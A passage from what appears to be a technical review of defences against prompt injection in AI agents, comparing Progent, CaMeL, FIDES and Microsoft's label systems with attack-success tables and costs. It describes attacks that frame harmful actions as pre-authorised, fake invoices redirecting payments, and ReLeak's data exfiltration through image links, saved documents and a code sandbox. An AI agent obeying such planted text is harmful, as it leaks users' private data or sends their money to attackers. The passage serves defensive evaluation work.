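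They chose Progent, which controls an agent's tool permissions and does not label data. A language model writes rules for the user's request, such as which tools the agent may call and with which arguments, and ordinary software checks each call against those rules. The model can update the rules as the agent works. *Progent* (2025) reports that the system cut the success rate of AgentDojo's attacks from 41.2% to 2.2%.

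An attacker can target the rule updates because the model that writes them also reads tool results. Narisetty and colleagues wrote an injection that presents the harmful action as a routine step the user has already authorised, to get that model to permit it. They ran each test three times, with Qwen2.5-7B as both the agent and the rule writer. The table shows the average attack success rate.

| Environment | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
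|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent withstood the adaptive attack, but the test was weak because the attack used a single hand-written template that was never revised in response to results. The attacks that broke the filters went through many rounds of revision. The template's polite disguise probably made the agent less likely to follow the injected instructions, which would explain why this attack did worse than the standard one. The office results can't be used to judge Progent, because the small model did not act on the planted text even without a defence.

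Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and call the result preliminary. They also work for a company that builds security tools of this type. Since Progent has no labels, the test provides little evidence about CaMeL or FIDES.

### Stronger tests of CaMeL

AutoDojo, the benchmark by Ma and colleagues, uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to adapt its attacks. The model receives a ranked list of earlier injections and the number of times each worked. It suggests why some failed, writes a new injection and tries it on the defended agent. It gets six rounds for each attack goal and isn't told which defence is running.

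The next table shows results for an agent using GPT-4o-mini. PIGuard is a filter, and DRIFT restricts the agent to a plan made from the user's request. ROPE, which some of the same researchers built, blocks a tool call if a sensitive argument came from untrusted content.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
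| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

One of the attacks that got past PIGuard was a bill with no obvious instruction in it. It said that the payee's account had changed, and the agent paid the attacker. Plausible wording is less useful against CaMeL and ROPE because they check where an account number came from.

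Across the five models in the main tests, between 0% and 1.8% of adaptive attacks on CaMeL succeeded, about the same rate as for the fixed attack. This is much better evidence than the Progent test, but AutoDojo changes only the text of an attack, so it doesn't test attacks that exploit wrong labels, side channels or users who approve too readily. Ma and colleagues didn't test FIDES, and they left out AgentDojo's office environment, the one most like a personal mailbox, because agents there often completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's.

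Planted facts are harder to stop than planted instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested false data on agents using GPT-5.2. Some attacks imitated the markers that separate pieces of data, which made CaMeL's quarantined model extract the wrong value. The attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time without a defence, 25.0% with CaMeL running but its policies off, and 23.1% with its normal policies. A strict version that also tracked implicit flows stopped all the attacks.

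These results do not contradict AutoDojo's, because CaMeL was not designed to stop corrupted data that causes no leak of private data. The paper's researchers also had to extend the policies to check the assistant's final answer, and they warn that complete policies would be much harder to write for real products.

*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) also found that the policies were weaker than the software enforcing them. It tested CoDA, a system that restricts an agent's workflow, against an attacker who knew about the defence. No attack succeeded with ideal policies, but about 10% of the banking attacks succeeded when a language model selected the policies.

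### Running costs

The papers measure costs in different ways, so the figures below do not give a ranking.

| System | Reported cost compared with an undefended agent |
|---|---|
| CaMeL | 2.82 times the input tokens and 2.73 times the output tokens, for the median task |
| RTBAS | About twice the tokens and time, on banking tasks |
| Progent | About 15 times as many model calls per task, in the Qwen test |
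| FIDES | No overall figure |

Progent makes its extra calls to write the rules and then to reconsider them around each tool call. A call that updates a rule may be much shorter than one that plans a task, so 15 times as many calls may not cost 15 times as much. Delay matters at least as much as cost for an assistant that people use interactively, but RTBAS is the only one of the four with a delay figure here.

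Someone also has to prepare each tool. Microsoft has published a gateway that adds labels to tools that lack them. It works with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. For each tool on a new server, a developer has to:

- describe the structure of its results;
- write a function that works out the labels on those results;
- write a policy for calls to the tool, or choose a built-in one.

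Each of AgentDojo's 74 tools would therefore need a description, a function and a decision about policies. A commercial assistant may connect to many more tools, and their suppliers can change them at any time.

Ma and colleagues did not run CaMeL on AgentDyn, the newer benchmark with longer tasks, because CaMeL would have needed extensive new policies. They cite an earlier test on AgentDyn without such policies, in which no attack on CaMeL succeeded but CaMeL also completed no tasks with any model.

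Microsoft suggests a shortcut based on descriptions that many MCP tools already include. A program could always allow a tool that only reads from a closed system, allow a web search only if its arguments are public, and ask the user before any destructive call. It could label results from open systems as untrusted and results that require a login as private. This saves work, but such broad labels would cause more label creep. A mailbox requires a login but also contains strangers' text, and if its supplier described it as a closed system, the shortcut might never mark that text as untrusted.

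### What has shipped

By late 2026, Microsoft had released several parts of an information-flow system, mostly for programmers. The table also includes two related controls for Microsoft's office assistant.

| Control | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from GitHub's MCP server | Optional | Marks data from public repositories as public and untrusted, and from private ones as private and trusted |
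| Label checks in GitHub Copilot CLI, a programming agent | Experimental, behind a setting | Keeps one label for the context and checks calls to some GitHub tools |
| Security module in Microsoft Agent Framework | Included, but developers must configure it | Hides untrusted results in variables and checks calls |
| Labelling gateway | Open-source prototype | Adds labels and policies to other tools, including some for Microsoft mail and Teams |
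| Limits on external email in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Preview, off by default | Stops Copilot from drawing on external or untrusted mail |
| Inherited tags in Microsoft 365 Copilot | In use since July 2026 | Gives a new file the highest confidentiality tag among its sources |

None of the four label systems is a default, and in its article, Microsoft announces no label checks for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the product that ReLeak attacked. Only the inherited tags work without someone switching them on, but they label files without controlling where an answer can go.

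Narisetty and colleagues warn that the released version of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. A safer default would treat unlabelled data as untrusted and private, though forgotten labels would then block harmless work.

In one of Microsoft's examples, an assistant has read Priya's email with early sales figures and is about to reply to Marco, who isn't allowed to see them. Only the user may read text based on both emails, so the permitted-flow rule blocks the reply. But the same article's sample policy for Teams messages allows any message that satisfies either of the two basic rules. A similar policy for email would let the assistant send Marco the figures if the program trusted both colleagues' emails.

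Some products limit outgoing data without tracking labels through the model. Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026) describes a small company's connector for Proton mail. In one mode, the assistant can file and draft messages but has no tool for sending them. When sending is on, the connector refuses to send to any address that has appeared only in the body of an email or in an attachment. The user can make exceptions in a settings file that the assistant cannot change.

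This would stop an email that tells the assistant to forward invoices to an unfamiliar address. It would not stop one that asks for the invoices in a reply, because the connector accepts addresses from an email's sender and copy fields, which the attacker controls. It also would not prevent a misjudged message to a familiar contact such as a manager. Considus requires a confirmation before sending, but describes it as "a speed bump and not a wall" because a misled assistant could set the confirmation itself.

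### Applying the permitted-flow rule to ReLeak

The three ReLeak attacks show that a program's ability to prevent leaks depends heavily on which exits it checks. The following analysis is based on the published attacks, not on testing.

Suppose Copilot has read a hostile email and a confidential file that only the user may open. Its context is then untrusted, and the user is its only permitted reader.

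| Exit | What a check on tool calls would see | Apparent recipient | Actual recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image address, through Bing | Nothing, because the address is in the reply | The user | The attacker |
| Link in a saved document | A file saved to the user's own storage | The user | The attacker |
| Code sandbox | A calculation in an isolated environment | The user | The attacker |

A check that relied on the apparent recipients would let all three through, but the permitted-flow rule would block them if it were applied to the actual recipients, because the attacker is not in {user}.

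Checking only tool calls cannot stop the image attack, and FIDES does not check replies to the user by default. The program would have to treat the reply's text as data sent to the user and any image address as data sent to an outside server. It could then remove the image and still show the answer.

Microsoft's article suggests treating links as public unless the site is on an approved list. If Bing were on that list, the image attack would get through, so any approved site that forwards requests would also have to count as public.

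Saving a private document to the user's own storage is normally fine. According to Antipov, however, the leak happened when Microsoft's servers processed the saved file, one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, and nobody had to open it. To prevent this, either the program would need to check the links inside a document before saving it, or the background software would need to read the document's label and block requests to outside addresses.

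A developer who relied on Microsoft's assurance that the sandbox had no network access would have listed the user as the only recipient of data passed to code running there. Treating the sandbox as a destination that anyone could read would have blocked the leak, but it would also stop the assistant from running calculations on a private spreadsheet.

The trusted-action rule could also block the file and code attacks, because the hostile email had made the context untrusted. However, the program would have to treat saving files and running code as consequential actions, so an assistant that had read one outside email could no longer do either without approval. Hiding the email in a variable, as FIDES does, would avoid much of this restriction. But Copilot's search adds passages from emails directly to the context, so the program would have to label and hide those passages before the model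 read them.
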